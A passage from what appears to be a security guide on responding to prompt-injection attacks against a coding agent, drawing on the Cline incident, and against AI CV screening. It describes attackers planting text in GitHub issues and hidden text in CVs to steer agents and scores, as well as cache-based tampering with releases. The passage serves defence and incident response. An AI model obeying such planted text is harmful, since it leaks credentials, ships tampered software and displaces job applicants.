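| Coding | The credentials that each job can reach, including through a shared cache | What to revoke |
| Coding | The commit and workflow run behind each release | Which releases are genuine |
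| Screening | The original CV, the extracted text and anything the software removed | What the applicant submitted and what the model read |
| Screening | The prompt, the score, the model version and any other CVs in the same prompt | Whose scores the payload could have changed |
| Screening | The ranking and cut-off at each decision, and who made it | Who lost a place |

In the Cline case, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* used GH Archive, an outside record of GitHub activity, to trace a series of test issues that the attacker had opened and closed on 31 January 2026, more than two weeks before the unauthorised release. Projects can no longer count on GH Archive for this. Nakibly and Babo found that for August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as their own complete crawl.

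The agent should not be able to read or change these records. Logs of tool calls may contain secrets that an attacker wants, so few people should have access to them, and they should not appear in a public workflow log.

### Responding to an attack on a coding agent

The operator should first disable the workflow and cancel any runs in progress. Rewording the prompt instead leaves the agent exposed while someone checks whether the new wording works. Before deleting anything, the operator should save the raw issue or pull request and the run's logs.

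The operator should next revoke every credential the job could reach, not only those that appeared in a comment, and then try each old one to confirm that the service rejects it. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of its incident, Rizwan (2026) reports that Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's publication but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff didn't notice the mistake because npm's management page, which they had checked, didn't list the exposed token and so showed no active tokens. Cline now requires staff to test the revocation itself or match the credential's fingerprint.

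If the job shared a cache with other workflows, the operator should also clear it before any release job runs with the new credentials. Otherwise, altered software in the cache could steal those too.

The third task is to check everything the project published or merged while it was exposed, starting from when it added the vulnerable workflow rather than when someone noticed the attack. Cline went back to 21 December 2025, just over eight weeks before the unauthorised release. For its editor extensions, it matched every published version to a label in the source code and an authorised release run. For npm, it also downloaded each package and compared it file by file with the source.

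Comparing the files is the stronger check, because a tampered release could still come from an authorised run. In the attack that Khan described, a genuine release job loads altered software from the cache. Cline found no other unauthorised release and no unauthorised commits.

Neither check finds a forged review, because a maintainer really did merge the change. If the agent reviewed code during the exposure, a person should review the merged changes again, starting with those that affected logins, secrets, workflows or agent configuration files. If a bad release went out, the project should withdraw it, publish a clean version and tell users how to check which version they have.

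The operator then has to remove the attacker's text. Closing an issue leaves the text readable, and an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could read it months later. Projects rarely remove it. Of the nine attacks in the GitHub census that were no longer intact in November 2026, seven were bait issues that the attacker's own account had deleted. Only one targeted project, Microsoft's Wassette, had deleted the attacker's post.

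Before turning the agent back on, the operator should replay the saved payload under the new settings in a disposable repository. Cline chose not to restore its issue-sorting agent, and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

All of this depends on someone reading the first warning. Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's report, and has since begun setting up a formal process with response deadlines. A smaller project can at least publish a security contact and name the person who checks it.

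### Responding to a manipulated CV

A payload in a CV rarely requires as fast a response, unless the agent has tools. If it has a mailbox or access to other applicants' records, the employer should disconnect those tools, revoke their credentials and check what the agent sent or changed. The employer may also have to report a leak of other people's CVs to a regulator within a legal deadline.

In the more common case, the employer should first preserve the original file and pause decisions on that opening, including any decision to reject the applicant.

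The employer then has to find every decision that the payload could have affected. The same person may have applied for several jobs, and other applicants may have used the same hidden text. Searching the stored text for that passage finds exact copies. A detector finds other kinds of hidden text, and Zhang and colleagues ran theirs over CVs going back to 2019. Such a search can also uncover manipulations that no one noticed at the time.

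A payload may not have changed the outcome, so the employer should score the CV again with and without the hidden text, several times each, using the same model version as before. If the scores match, the payload probably didn't displace another applicant. If they differ and the model scored each CV separately, the other scores still stand, and the employer only has to correct this one and rebuild the ranking. If they differ and several CVs shared a prompt, the payload could have changed any of their scores, so the employer has to rescore all of them.

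The corrected ranking shows who fell below the cut-off because of the payload. A recruiter should read those applications in full instead of relying on the new scores. If the job is still open, the employer can invite anyone who deserved an interview. If the job has been filled, the employer can tell the displaced applicants what happened and consider them for the next suitable opening.

The hiring manager needs to know about the hidden text before making an offer, and so do the people responsible for data protection and employment law. If the employer bought the screening product, it should also tell the vendor, because other customers may have the same vulnerability. It should send the hidden text and a description of how it got through, but leave out the applicant's name.
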